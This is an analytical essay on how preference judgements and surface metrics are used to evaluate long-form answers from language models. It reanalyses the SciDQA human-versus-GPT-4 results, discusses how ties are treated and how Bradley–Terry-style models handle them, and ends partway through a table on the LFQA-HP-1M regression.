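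The scores may contain some information about quality. The human lead is widest (4.0 points) where the judge preferred the human answer, narrower (2.3) for ties and narrowest (1.5) where the judge preferred GPT-4's. If the human answers have a fixed advantage of about two points, perhaps because of their length or style, the rest of the gap favours the answer the judge preferred. This evidence is weak, though, because an extra gap of 20 points on one question out of about eight could produce the whole difference between 1.5 and 4.0.

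### Why group averages can't show how often the score picks the winner

Anyone who wants to use the surface score in place of a judge needs to know the share of pairs in which the better answer also has the higher score. That share can't be worked out from the averages in the table.

The group in which the judge preferred the human answer has about eight questions and an average gap of 4.0 points. The two invented sets of gaps below both fit these figures.

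| Human score minus GPT-4 score on eight questions | Average gap | Human answer scores higher on |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 8 of 8 |
| 14, 14, 14, −2, −2, −2, −2, −2 | 4.0 | 3 of 8 |

In the first case, the score picks the judge's choice every time. In the second, a coin would do better.

The group where the judge preferred GPT-4 is just as uncertain. The human answers lead by an average of 1.5 points over about six questions, so they might have the higher score on all six, contrary to the judge's preference. But the average would also be 1.5 if the human answer led by 14 points on one question and trailed by 1 on each of the other five, and then the score would match the judge's choice on five of the six. Across the groups, the published averages are compatible with the judge's choice having the higher score in as few as 3 of the 14 decided pairs or as many as 13.

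The scores for each question would settle the matter. Singh and colleagues have released the questions and the papers' titles, abstracts and full texts, but the description of their code repository doesn't mention the 28 human answers, the verdicts or the individual scores.

### What goes into an average

Averaging metrics that behave differently causes further trouble in the study's main results. Three of the five metrics in the average are ROUGE scores, so ROUGE makes up 60% of it. In the conference version, this is enough to put a weak model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, above GPT-4. This version lacks the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Both models worked from the full paper, but Llama 2 couldn't take it in all at once, so it wrote an answer from each segment and Google's Gemini Pro chose among them.

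| Conference version, full paper | Llama 2 7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 44.1 | 28.8 |
| ROUGE-2 | 14.6 | 8.3 |
| ROUGE-L | 34.0 | 17.6 |
| BLEURT | 36.3 | 40.5 |
| BERTScore | 55.2 | 55.7 |
| Average of the five | 36.8 | 30.2 |
| Rating by an LLM judge, out of 5 | 2.73 | 4.05 |

GPT-4 scores higher than Llama 2 on BLEURT and very slightly higher on BERTScore, but Llama 2 is ahead on ROUGE, which counts three times in the average. Llama 2 therefore has the highest average of the 18 models in this test, and GPT-4 comes fourteenth. Counting ROUGE only once would shrink Llama 2's lead from 6.6 points to 2.7. The LLM judge, Prometheus, a model trained to mark other models' answers, put GPT-4 first. Singh and colleagues acknowledge in this version that automated metrics are not very reliable, and say they used them to avoid the cost of manual annotation.

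The preprint uses a different average, with six equally weighted parts: the mean of the three ROUGE scores, BLEURT, BERTScore, and ratings by three LLM judges (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini). The judges compare each answer with the reference and rate its relevance, accuracy, completeness and conciseness. Half of the average therefore measures resemblance in wording, and the other half consists of LLM ratings of quality. The two halves give opposite results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

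| Preprint, full paper | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Contribution to GPT-4o's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ROUGE | 10.0 | 26.2 | +2.7 |
| BLEURT | 33.1 | 40.3 | +1.2 |
| BERTScore | 48.4 | 57.4 | +1.5 |
| Mean of the three LLM judges | 68.1 | 66.8 | −0.7 |
| Composite | 49.3 | 54.0 | +4.7 |

GPT-4o's 4.7-point lead comes entirely from the surface metrics, and the judges slightly preferred GPT-4's answers. Singh and colleagues cite the two models' similar judge ratings to explain why their comparison with GPT-4, carried out before GPT-4o existed, is still informative. The composite alone would suggest that GPT-4o was much better than GPT-4.

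GPT-4's surface scores also differ between the two versions of the paper, for what looks like the same task. Its mean ROUGE is 18.2 in the conference version and 10.0 in the preprint, and neither version explains the change. Combining the conference version's surface scores with the preprint's judge ratings would give GPT-4 a composite of 53.1 and leave GPT-4o ahead by less than a point. This is only a rough check, because the judges may have read a different set of answers. The 28-question table seems to belong with the conference version. GPT-4 averages 33.2 in the table, close to its 30.2 across the dataset in the conference version and far from the 22.3 that the preprint's scores would give.

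### A probable error of scale

The preprint's composites have another problem in the condition where models saw only the question. For at least eight models in this condition, the BLEURT and BERTScore values lie between 0.3 and 0.5, while most values in the paper lie between about 10 and 60. The conference version reports the same condition for the same models, and the table below compares four of them.

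| Question only | BLEURT, preprint | BLEURT, conference | BERTScore, preprint | BERTScore, conference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Instruct 2B | 41.1 | 41.1 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Falcon Instruct 7B | 0.4 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 52.7 |
| Mistral Instruct 7B | 0.4 | 42.3 | 0.5 | 52.6 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.3 | 27.4 | 0.4 | 42.9 |

The mean ROUGE of each of these models is the same in both versions, so the answers are very probably the same too. Dividing the conference values by 100 and rounding gives the small numbers in the preprint. Someone probably entered these scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged them with scores out of 100. Singh and colleagues don't mention this, but it is hard to think of another explanation that would fit so many entries.

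The slip makes the affected models' scores without the paper much too low, which exaggerates how much the paper helped them. The preprint reports the largest improvement, 25 points, for Vicuna 7B, an open chatbot model from 2023, and takes this as a sign that the model uses the full text effectively. With the conference values restored, Vicuna's question-only composite rises from 21.3 to 32.9 and its improvement falls to 13.5 points.

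The correction removes almost all of Falcon's gain from being given the paper. The preprint lists Falcon among seven models that do better with the paper, and its composite score rises from 28.5 with the question alone to 44.3 with retrieved passages. But the corrected question-only score is 43.8, so the gain is half a point, and Falcon does slightly worse with the full text than with no paper.

The LLM judges' ratings were on the right scale throughout, and they show the same difference between the two models. Falcon's average rating is 51.8 both with the question alone and with the full paper. Vicuna's rises from 40.1 with the question alone to 60.5 with the full paper, although some of that increase may be due to Llama 3.1 70B, which picked the best of the several answers Vicuna wrote for each paper.

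## What ties and rejected pairs do to a preference result

The judge in the SciDQA comparison picked a winner for only half of the 28 questions. The percentages Singh and colleagues report correspond to 9 ties, 8 wins for the human, 6 wins for GPT-4 and 5 pairs in which neither answer was acceptable. From these counts, a reader could report that GPT-4 beat the human 21% of the time or that it did at least as well 71% of the time. Both figures are correct and differ only in how they treat the 14 pairs without a winner.

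### Label schemes

Researchers who collect preference judgements mostly use one of four sets of labels.

| Scheme | Verdicts the judge can give | What nobody can recover afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | A or B | Whether the judge saw any real difference |
| Choice with tie | A, B or tie | Whether two tied answers were both good or both bad |
| Choice with tie and "neither acceptable" | A, B, tie or neither | Which of two rejected answers was better, and whether a losing answer was acceptable |
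| Graded preference | "A is much better", "A is slightly better" and so on | Whether either answer was acceptable |

Krishna and colleagues gave their volunteers the second scheme. SciDQA uses the third, as does Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors ask two anonymous language models a question and vote on the answers. A graded preference separates a narrow win from a clear one, but judges may disagree about what "slightly" means.

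### What a tie can mean

A judge may call a tie because both answers are good, or because they have different faults that seem equally serious, such as a small error in one and a missing point in the other. A tie of either kind is evidence that GPT-4 did as well as the human. But the judge may also call a tie because they don't know enough to tell which answer is right or haven't read closely enough to notice a difference, in which case the tie is evidence only about the judge.

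Instructions to judges often combine these meanings. For example, a prompt for an LLM judge in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) asks for a tie if the outputs are equal in quality or the judge can't decide between them.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested whether a draw means that two models are equally good. They used three sets of Chatbot Arena votes, on text, web search and images, in which 30% to 40% of votes were draws. Rating systems usually move the two models' ratings closer together after a draw. Tang and colleagues went through the votes in order and predicted each result from the current ratings. Their predictions improved by 0.5% to 3% in relative terms, depending on the rating system, when they ignored draws in updating the ratings. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference. If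 draws were good evidence of equal ability, ignoring them should have made the predictions worse.

Draws seem to depend more on the question than on the gap between the two models' ratings, which made hardly any difference. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 questions for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the questions it rated easiest and 35% more likely on those it rated most objective.

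This fits Singh and colleagues' explanation that SciDQA's ties came from simpler questions. That explanation also makes the ties less informative about the writers. If easy questions produce ties between almost any two competent writers, a dataset with more easy questions will make GPT-4 look closer to human performance, even with the same model and the same human writers.

### Why "neither acceptable" is a different kind of verdict

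To say that one answer is better than another, a judge only has to compare the two. To reject both, the judge has to compare each with a standard of what is good enough. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, put this into a simple model. The judge sees two answers of quality $q_A$ and $q_B$, has a threshold $r$, and rejects both answers if

$$\max(q_A, q_B) < r$$

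A judge who chooses "neither acceptable" is therefore rating both answers against a standard, whereas the other labels compare the answers with each other. Two judges could always agree on which answer is better and still report different results, because the stricter one would reject some pairs where the other picked a winner.

Thresholds also change over time. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that did not change during that period. For a given pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. The share of ties stayed flat. In 2024, which accounts for most of the votes, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner also stayed flat.

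A change in who was voting can't explain the whole rise, because the same voters became harsher too. Harder questions might explain some of it, which can't be ruled out because the public records don't include the question text. But the trend hardly changed when Chen and colleagues controlled for language, length and several measures of difficulty. A judge used to today's models would probably reject more of SciDQA's answers than Singh and colleagues did.

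When a judge rejects both answers, the label also doesn't show which one the judge thought was less bad. If the SciDQA judge had leaned towards GPT-4 in all five rejected pairs, GPT-4 would have led by 11 to 8, and if the judge had leaned towards the human in all five, the human would have led by 13 to 6.

How often judges use each label varies a great deal. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a site where researchers ask about the scientific literature and compare long answers from two models. The site has the same four labels as SciDQA and Chatbot Arena.

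| | Pairs judged | Winner | Tie | Neither acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciDQA | 28 | 50% | 32% | 18% |
| Chatbot Arena, May 2023 to August 2024 | 1,795,852 | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| SciArena | 20,832 | 89% | 8% | 3% |

The last two columns for Chatbot Arena add up to 36%. This is within the range Tang and colleagues report for draws, so their draws probably include the "both are bad" votes.

SciArena's low rejection rate may be due to better answers, since its models are mostly newer than GPT-4 and work from papers found by a search system. The rate may also be low because researchers on SciArena see only the two answers and their citations, while SciDQA's judge had a reference answer and could see what both answers had missed. The table doesn't show how much each difference contributes.

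### Counting rules

A win rate is the share of comparisons that one side wins, but there are several ways to calculate it when some comparisons have no winner. The table shows the results of applying six rules to SciDQA's verdicts.

| Rule | Human | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Wins as a share of all 28 pairs | 29% | 21% |
| Wins as a share of the 14 decided pairs | 57% | 43% |
| Half a win for each tie, rejected pairs left out | 54% | 46% |
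| Half a win for each tie and each rejected pair | 54% | 46% |
| "At least as good": wins and ties, out of all 28 | 61% | 54% |
| "At least as good", with rejected pairs as draws | 79% | 71% |

The human leads under every rule because each rule gives both sides the same credit for a tie or a rejected pair, so the choice of rule changes only the size of the lead. Seeing just one side's figure can easily mislead a reader. "GPT-4 was at least as good as a human in 71% of cases" sounds like a victory for GPT-4, but the human was at least as good as GPT-4 in 79%.

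The rule for counting ties can change which of two studies looks more favourable to a model. Suppose a model wins 30 comparisons, loses 20 and ties 50 in one study, and wins 57 and loses 43 with no ties in another. If ties are left out, the model does better in the first study, by 60% to 57%. If each tie counts as half a win, it does better in the second, by 57% to 55%.

None of these rules shows how often GPT-4's answers were good enough to use. A rough estimate is possible if the judge chose "neither acceptable" whenever both answers fell short, because every winning or tied answer was then satisfactory. GPT-4 won or tied 15 pairs, so at least 54% of its answers were satisfactory. It lost another 8 pairs, and if its answers in all of those were also satisfactory, the figure rises to 82%. The same reasoning gives a range of 61% to 82% for the human answers. The four labels aren't enough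 to narrow these ranges, because the judge never recorded whether a losing answer was acceptable.

### How much 14 decided pairs can show

The usual way to test a split like 8 to 6 is to calculate how often chance alone would produce one at least as uneven. If the judge had tossed a coin for each of the 14 decided pairs, the split would have been at least this uneven, in either direction, about 79% of the time. This probability is the p-value, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 5%. To reach that threshold with 14 pairs, one side would have had to win by at least 12 to 2.

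For 8 wins out of 14, the exact 95% confidence interval for the human's true win rate in decided pairs runs from about 29% to 82%. The data are compatible both with a human writer who usually loses to GPT-4 and with one who wins four times out of five.

If the true split among decided pairs is 8 to 6, researchers would need about 380 decided pairs for an 80% chance of a significant result. That would take about 760 questions if half of all comparisons again ended without a winner. At the $3.25 per judgement that Xu and colleagues paid their experts, the judging alone would cost about $2,500, and somebody would also have to read the papers and write 760 answers. With SciDQA's 14 decided pairs, the true split would have to be about 89 to 11 to give the same 80% chance.

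Win rates become more precise only slowly as votes are added. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) ran simulations with a statistical model of Chatbot Arena votes to estimate how often a new version of a language model beats a related one. The typical error in the win rate was 4.8 percentage points with 100 decided votes between the two, 2.8 points with 300 and 1.5 with 1,000. At the same rate, the error with 14 votes would be about 13 points, nearly twice the 7-point gap between 57% and an even split.

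These calculations account only for chance variation in which questions were included. A different human writer or judge might have produced a different result, and adding more questions would not reduce that uncertainty.

### The Bradley–Terry and Davidson models

Researchers who compare many writers or models need a way to combine the results of different pairings. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a positive number, its strength λ. The probability that competitor *i* beats competitor *j* is

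$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \lambda_j}$$

With only two competitors, the best estimate of the ratio of their strengths is the ratio of their wins. For SciDQA this is 8/6, or 1.33 in the human's favour.

The two probabilities in this model add up to 1, so it doesn't allow for ties. Chatbot Arena's organisers therefore counted a tie as half a win for each side, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024). *RSI Arena* (2026) applies the same rule to "both are bad" votes, so a pair of answers judged bad affects the ratings in the same way as a pair judged equally good.

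Davidson proposed a more principled solution in 1970, which adds one parameter, ν, for how common ties are. *Modelling and analysis of rank ordered data with ties* (2022) gives the probabilities in this form (with δ in place of ν):

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \lambda_j + \nu\sqrt{\lambda_i \lambda_j}} \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{\lambda_i \lambda_j}}{\lambda_i + \lambda_j + \nu\sqrt{\lambda_i \lambda_j}}$$

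If ν is 0, ties never happen and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. The model fits SciDQA's 8 human wins, 6 GPT-4 wins and 9 ties when the strengths are 8 and 6 and the tie term is 9, which makes ν = 9/√48, or about 1.3. With this value, two equally strong writers would tie in 39% of their comparisons. The perfect fit is not evidence for the model, because two free parameters can always reproduce three shares that add up to 1.

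The strength ratio is still 1.33, as if the ties had not happened. Rao and Kupper's model of 1967 gives a different answer. It assumes that a judge calls a tie when the difference between two answers is too small to notice. As *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains, Davidson required the ratio of two competitors' chances of winning to equal the ratio of their strengths, and Rao and Kupper's model does not have this property. The estimate of the human's advantage depends on the treatment:

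| Treatment of pairs without a winner | Human strength ÷ GPT-4 strength |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, decided pairs only | 1.33 |
| Davidson, with ties | 1.33 |
| Rao–Kupper, with ties | 1.23 |
| Bradley–Terry, half a win for each tie | 1.19 |
| Bradley–Terry, half a win for each tie and rejected pair | 1.15 |

With 28 pairs, these differences are tiny compared with the uncertainty from chance. They matter more on a leaderboard with a million votes, where chance errors are small and the choice of model has a noticeable effect.

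Davidson's model and Rao and Kupper's both imply that ties become rarer as two competitors' strengths move apart. Tang and colleagues found almost no such effect, but this is weaker evidence against Davidson's model than it seems. In Davidson's model with ν at 1.3, a competitor twice as strong as its opponent would tie 38% of the time, compared with 39% for equals, and one ten times as strong would still tie 27% of the time. A decline this gradual would be hard to detect except between very unequal models, the only pairs for which Tang and colleagues found slightly fewer ties. Their result is stronger evidence against the common practice of treating each tie as a sign of equal ability.

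None of these models accounts for SciDQA's five rejected pairs. Multiplying both writers' strengths by ten changes none of the probabilities. Two excellent writers therefore get the same probabilities as two hopeless ones if the ratio of their strengths is the same, even though the hopeless writers would have far more rejected pairs.

Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, solve this by adding an imaginary "bad" competitor with a fixed strength of 1. The probability that the judge rejects both answers is then

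$$P(\text{neither}) = \frac{1}{1 + \lambda_i + \lambda_j}$$

In this model, the size of the strengths matters as well as their ratio. Fitting it to all 28 verdicts gives the human a strength of about 2.5 and GPT-4 about 2.1. If both strengths doubled, their ratio would stay the same, but the expected share of rejected pairs would fall from 18% to 10%. The sample is too small for these estimates to be reliable, but the calculation shows that "neither acceptable" verdicts carry information that a half-win rule discards.

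### Ties and agreement between judges

Ties also affect annotator agreement, the usual check on whether judges are reliable. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had two experts rank each set of long answers to computer-science questions, with ties allowed. The two experts agreed on 55.0% of pairs when a tie from one and a winner from the other counted as disagreement. Hwang and colleagues report that agreement rises to 82.9% when such cases get half credit.

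Giving half credit when only one expert calls a tie can't produce the reported agreement of 82.9%. The experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of pairs and different verdicts on 45.0%. Even if one of them had called a tie in every pair where they differed, half credit would add only 22.5 points and bring agreement to 77.5%. Hwang and colleagues may have given full credit instead. If so, one expert called a tie and the other picked a winner on 27.9% of pairs, they chose opposite winners on 17.1%, and half credit would give 69% agreement.

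An agreement figure under any of these rules means little unless it is compared with the level expected by chance. Suppose two judges ignore the answers and pick A, B or tie at random, each a third of the time. They will agree on 33% of pairs under the strict rule, 56% with half credit and 78% with full credit. A study that reports 80% agreement under a lenient rule may therefore have less reliable judges than one that reports 55% under a strict rule.

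Judges also agree less often when the two answers are similar. Hwang and colleagues' experts agreed on 55.3% of pairs from two similar, highly ranked systems and on 73.1% of pairs from the best and worst systems. If GPT-4's answers and a person's are close in quality, low agreement is likely even among careful judges.

### Tie thresholds for surface metrics

People often judge two answers to be tied, but most surface metrics almost never give two answers equal scores. BLEURT, for example, gives two different texts slightly different scores even if no reader would prefer either. A researcher checking such a metric against human judgements has to decide how small a score difference should count as a tie.

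Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) studied this problem in machine translation in *Ties Matter*. In the 2022 English–German contest data, human ratings tied for 53% of pairs, mostly because neither translation contained an error. Older statistics for comparing metrics with human ratings handled ties differently, and the choice of statistic could greatly change a metric's rank. GEMBA, which prompts GPT-4 to score translations and gives many tied scores, ranked first of 18 metrics under one statistic and fifteenth under another that treated its ties as errors.

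Deutsch and colleagues propose a simpler measure, the share of all pairs on which the metric and the human ratings agree, including agreement that a pair is tied. They choose a threshold ε for each metric and treat any smaller difference in scores as a tie, so that metrics without ties are not at a disadvantage. To set ε, they use a procedure called tie calibration, which tries many values and keeps the one that gives the highest agreement. GEMBA came sixth under this measure.

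The best threshold for BLEURT-20, the version that SciDQA uses, was 0.09, or 9 points on a scale of 0 to 100. At this threshold, BLEURT-20 agreed with the human ratings on 56.8% of pairs. A dummy metric that called every pair a tie scored 53.4%, so when more than half of the pairs are tied, an accuracy above 50% does not by itself show that a metric is useful.

A tie threshold chosen on one dataset may not work on another. For Chinese–English translation, the threshold that worked best on the 2021 data did poorly on the 2022 data, probably because ties had risen from 23% to 41% of pairs. Thresholds can also produce odd results, because two answers can each tie with a third without tying with each other. If three answers score 40, 42 and 44 and the threshold is 3, the first ties with the second and the second with the third, but the third beats the first.

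Hwang and colleagues instead chose thresholds that made the automatic scores produce ties about as often as the experts did. This uses less of the human data than tie calibration does, because it needs only the number of ties and not which pairs were tied. Tie calibration picks the threshold at which each metric scores best on the test data. That is fair for ranking metrics against one another, but it gives an optimistic estimate of how well any of them would do on new answers.

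### Whether to force a choice

Making judges pick a winner removes some of these problems. They can't use ties to save effort, and every pair contributes to the result. SciDQA would have had 28 decisions instead of 14, and a split of 20 to 8 would have been significant. Judges may also have weak preferences that they would otherwise record as ties, and these add up over many pairs if they are even slightly better than guesses. Pure guesses cancel out on average, so the expected result is the same as with half credit.

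This argument fails if judges decide close pairs by something other than quality. *RSI Arena*, for instance, reports that people prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers. Suppose SciDQA's judge had been forced to decide the 14 open pairs and had chosen the more polished answer, which was GPT-4's in 10 of them. GPT-4 would then have won by 16 to 12, and the result would not have shown that its lead came entirely from pairs in which the judge saw no difference in quality or thought both answers unacceptable.

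Forced choice also hides ambiguity when a rater considers more than one option reasonable. A judge who sees a good case for either answer and one who is certain that A is better could both record "A". *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares forced choice with a method in which raters mark every option they consider reasonable.

A researcher can get most of the benefits of both approaches by asking separate questions. The judge first picks the better answer, with or without the option of a tie, and then marks each answer as acceptable or unacceptable. In SciDQA this would have taken 84 short verdicts instead of 28. We would then know exactly what share of GPT-4's answers the judge found acceptable, whereas the published labels only narrow it to between 54% and 82%.

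## How often surface metrics pick the answer that people prefer

Larger studies have measured how often the better answer also gets the higher score, which SciDQA's published averages don't show. Researchers take pairs of answers for which a person has already chosen the better one, score both with a metric, and count how often the chosen answer scores higher. Most papers call this share the metric's accuracy, but "hit rate" is a safer name because a metric can match people's choices without separating true answers from false ones.

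### Chance, the human ceiling and system averages

If every pair has a winner, a coin has a hit rate of 50%. The practical ceiling is the rate at which people match each other, which was 80% for the experts hired by Xu and colleagues. A metric could in principle do better than that. Suppose every pair has a consensus winner, and each expert picks it with probability *p*, independently of the others. Two experts then agree with probability

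$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

which is 0.80 when *p* is about 0.89. A metric that always found the consensus winner would match a single expert 89% of the time.

A metric with a poor hit rate may still rank whole systems correctly. Suppose one system gives the better answer to all 400 questions in a test, and a metric has a hit rate of 55%, with independent errors. There is then about a 97% chance that the better system gets the higher score on most of the questions. With 28 questions, as in the SciDQA study, the chance is about 63%. More questions don't help if the errors share a cause, such as a bias towards short answers.

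### Experts' choices between GPT-3 and Reddit users

Xu and colleagues recruited 13 experts from 35 candidates who had done a paid trial, and had them judge 140 pairs of answers. Of these pairs, 75 had one answer from GPT-3 and one highly upvoted answer from Reddit. The other 65 had two Reddit answers, one with more votes. In each field, one to three experts judged every pair, which gave 260 judgements.

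| Field | Judgements of GPT-3 against a person | GPT-3 preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 20 | 90% |
| Law | 10 | 90% |
| Physics | 20 | 65% |
| Technology | 10 | 60% |
| Biology | 30 | 53% |
| Chemistry | 10 | 50% |
| History | 45 | 24% |

Xu and colleagues report that experts preferred GPT-3's answer 61.8% of the time. This is the average of the seven percentages, so history counts for only one seventh of it despite supplying almost a third of the judgements. If every judgement counts equally, the figure is 54% (78 of 145). The history questions were the longest and most complex, and people's answers to them averaged 356 words. Xu and colleagues say this is the likely reason GPT-3 did poorly on them.

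When both answers came from Reddit, the experts chose the one with more votes 62.4% of the time, averaged over fields, so votes only weakly predict which answer experts prefer.

Current models write far better answers than GPT-3 did. The judgements are still useful as a test of metrics.

### The metrics' hit rates

Xu and colleagues ran their metrics on the expert pairs and on two older collections. In the first, from Krishna and colleagues, volunteers compared a 2021 system's answers with human-written ones. In the second, crowd workers hired online judged answers from WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to search the web. The ROUGE scores are ROUGE-L, computed against other Reddit answers to the same question.

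| Rule for picking the winner | Expert pairs | WebGPT, person against model | WebGPT, model against model | Krishna and colleagues, person against model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher ROUGE | 58% | 53% | 53% | 43% |
| Higher BERTScore | 57% | 57% | 51% | 46% |
| Higher BLEURT | 62% | 52% | 54% | 42% |
| Longer answer | 68% | 52% | 57% | 61% |
| Another human judge | 80% | 73% | 73% | Not reported |

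On the expert pairs, choosing the longer answer picked the preferred one more often than any of the three surface metrics did. The comparison is slightly unfair because the metrics' figures cover 109 pairs, while the figure for length covers 129. The other 20 are history pairs, which had no spare Reddit answer to serve as a reference for the metrics. Even if the longer answer had won all 20, it would have won about 62% of the rest, about the same as BLEURT.

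The sample is also small. A hit rate of 58% on 109 pairs has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 49% to 67%, so ROUGE may have done no better than chance. The tested pairs may have been easier than average, too. Eleven of the original 140 are missing, probably because the two experts in physics or economics disagreed about them. The agreement figures for those fields imply about 11 such disagreements.

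Picking the longer answer may work as a rule because a longer answer has room to cover more of the question, which experts value. But the rule isn't reliable, since WebGPT's judges chose the shorter answer as more coherent in 62% of the pairs that compared a human-written answer with the model's.

Xu and colleagues also trained two language models on WebGPT's judgements to predict preferences. The models picked the preferred answer in 67% and 69% of the expert pairs, about as often as choosing the longer answer did, and in between 55% and 62% of the WebGPT pairs.

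All these figures leave out ties. Xu and colleagues started with WebGPT's 17,598 comparisons between models and removed the quarter or so that judges had rated as ties, which left 13,065. In the test set, 1,923 of 2,640 pairs had a winner. ROUGE picked the winner in 53% of those pairs, but it was right on only 39% of all 2,640 if a metric that never calls a tie is counted as wrong on every tie.

### How a metric can do worse than a coin

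All three surface metrics picked the preferred answer in less than 50% of the pairs from Krishna and colleagues. A metric unrelated to quality would score 50% if it favoured neither human-written nor GPT-4-written answers, but could score much lower if it favoured one of them.

Volunteers chose the human answer in 81% of the 419 decided pairs. Suppose a metric ignores quality and gives the higher score to the machine's answer in 61% of pairs, whichever answer is better. It then picks the human answer in 39%, and its hit rate is

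$$0.81 \times 0.39 + 0.19 \times 0.61 = 0.43$$

This equals ROUGE's result. A leaning towards the system's answers is plausible, because they had a higher average ROUGE-L than the human ones. Length probably contributed, since the human answers averaged 300 words and the system's averaged 182.

Reversing ROUGE's choices would raise the share of pairs where it picks the preferred answer to 57% here, but lower it to 42% on the expert pairs. Always choosing the human-written answer picks the preferred one in 81% of these pairs, more than any metric does, but would have failed badly on the economics and law questions.

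### What experts and crowd workers looked for

Xu and colleagues read 50 written explanations from their experts and 50 from WebGPT's crowd workers, and noted which qualities each person mentioned. Experts mentioned factual correctness 36 times and crowd workers 20 times. Completeness decided the choice for 12 experts and 6 crowd workers. Crowd workers were much more likely to decide by conciseness or the amount of specific detail, qualities a reader can judge without knowing the subject.

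Both groups named ease of understanding as the deciding factor more often than any other, and they did so at the same rate. That is reasonable for explanations aimed at non-experts, but it means that even an expert's preference depends partly on the writing.

Some of the difference between the groups may come from the forms they filled in. The experts' form asked them to point out factual errors and any part of the question left unanswered. WebGPT's judges could skip the explanation, and their explanations were about a quarter as long as the experts'. The two groups also saw different questions and answers.

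Still, some of the experts' corrections required knowledge of the subject. One Reddit user with a clotting disorder wrote that blood thinners make the body dissolve clots faster. An expert marked this as wrong because blood thinners can't break down clots. A crowd worker with only a few retrieved documents might well have missed the error.

Even experts can prefer different answers to the same question, and a metric that picks one answer can't match them all. Two physics experts compared answers about how a loudspeaker produces several frequencies at once, and one answer used ocean waves as an analogy. The first expert rejected that answer because ocean waves are transverse and sound waves are longitudinal. The second preferred it because the analogy made the explanation easier to follow.

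### A test with checked references

These results could be due to the Reddit references. The LFQA-E benchmark, by Fan and colleagues, is a more favourable test of surface metrics. It has 1,618 questions and 7,323 pairs, in English from Reddit and in Chinese from examinations. Two annotators with relevant academic backgrounds checked each reference, and Fan and colleagues dropped any that either annotator found invalid.

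The judges also worked from the reference. They listed its key information, looked for that information in each answer, and chose the answer that contained more of it, or called a tie. Each pair took about seven minutes. This procedure resembles overlap scoring much more than a free choice between two answers does.

Even so, the surface metrics barely beat chance. The table averages the English and Chinese results.

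| Rule or judge | All pairs | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer | 47.7% | 49.8% |
| ROUGE-1 | 52.6% | 55.7% |
| BERTScore | 53.3% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 63.9% |
| o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model | 60.9% | 65.8% |
| People with doctorates | 79.9% | Not reported |

The right-hand column comes from the appendix of Fan and colleagues. ROUGE and BERTScore almost never give exact ties, so the rise in their figures implies that people called a tie in about 3% to 4% of the English pairs and 7% to 8% of the Chinese ones. Ties therefore explain little of the gap between the metrics' choices and people's. The LLM judges, however, rarely recognised ties. GPT-4o was the best of the seven models tested, but when people had called a tie, it agreed in only 9.2% of the English cases and 14.6% of the Chinese ones.

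Choosing the longer answer matched the judges' preference 42.8% of the time in English, compared with about 48% for random guessing. The same rule beat ROUGE on the 2023 expert pairs. It probably did worse than guessing here because these judges had instructions to look for specific information and ignore the rest.

Fan and colleagues deliberately chose hard pairs. The human answers had similar marks or votes, and the model answers came from two models of similar strength, Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers avoided stronger models because their annotators would have struggled to separate the answers. They also used GPT-4o to rewrite and tidy the human answers, which removed some differences in style. ROUGE might do better on pairs with a larger gap in quality.

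Newer LLM judges were only modestly better than GPT-4o. GPT-5, since replaced by stronger models, reached 62.5% on LFQA-E. On the expert data from Xu and colleagues, Fan and colleagues report 68.9% for GPT-5, 70.0% for GPT-4o and 74.2% for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba. With so few pairs, none of these scores is clearly better than the 68% that Xu and colleagues got by choosing the longer answer.

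### What 1.3 million preferences reward

A low hit rate counts against a metric only if the preferences are a good standard. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) examines which qualities the preferred answers have. It assembles 1.3 million preferences on about 300,000 questions from existing collections, and uses a language model to discard prompts that didn't call for a long explanation.

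The largest source of these preferences, SHP-2, derives them from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, so many of them are not direct judgements of a pair. If a later comment has a higher score than an earlier one, SHP-2 labels the later comment as preferred. This rule corrects for the extra votes that early comments collect, but people also upvote jokes and popular opinions.

Jahan and colleagues took a sample of about 5,000 pairs, of which 70% came from SHP-2, and scored every answer on nine qualities with automatic tools. They then fitted a logistic regression, a simple model that predicts the winner from the differences in scores:

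$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_k w_k (a_k - b_k)}}$$

Here *a* and *b* are the two answers' scores on quality *k*, and *w* is the weight the model learned for that quality. The last column shows what each weight implies for an answer that scores one point higher on that quality and the same on the others, assuming the weights apply to the rescaled scores, most of which run from 1 to 5.

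| Quality | Weight | Chance of being preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.59 | 64% |
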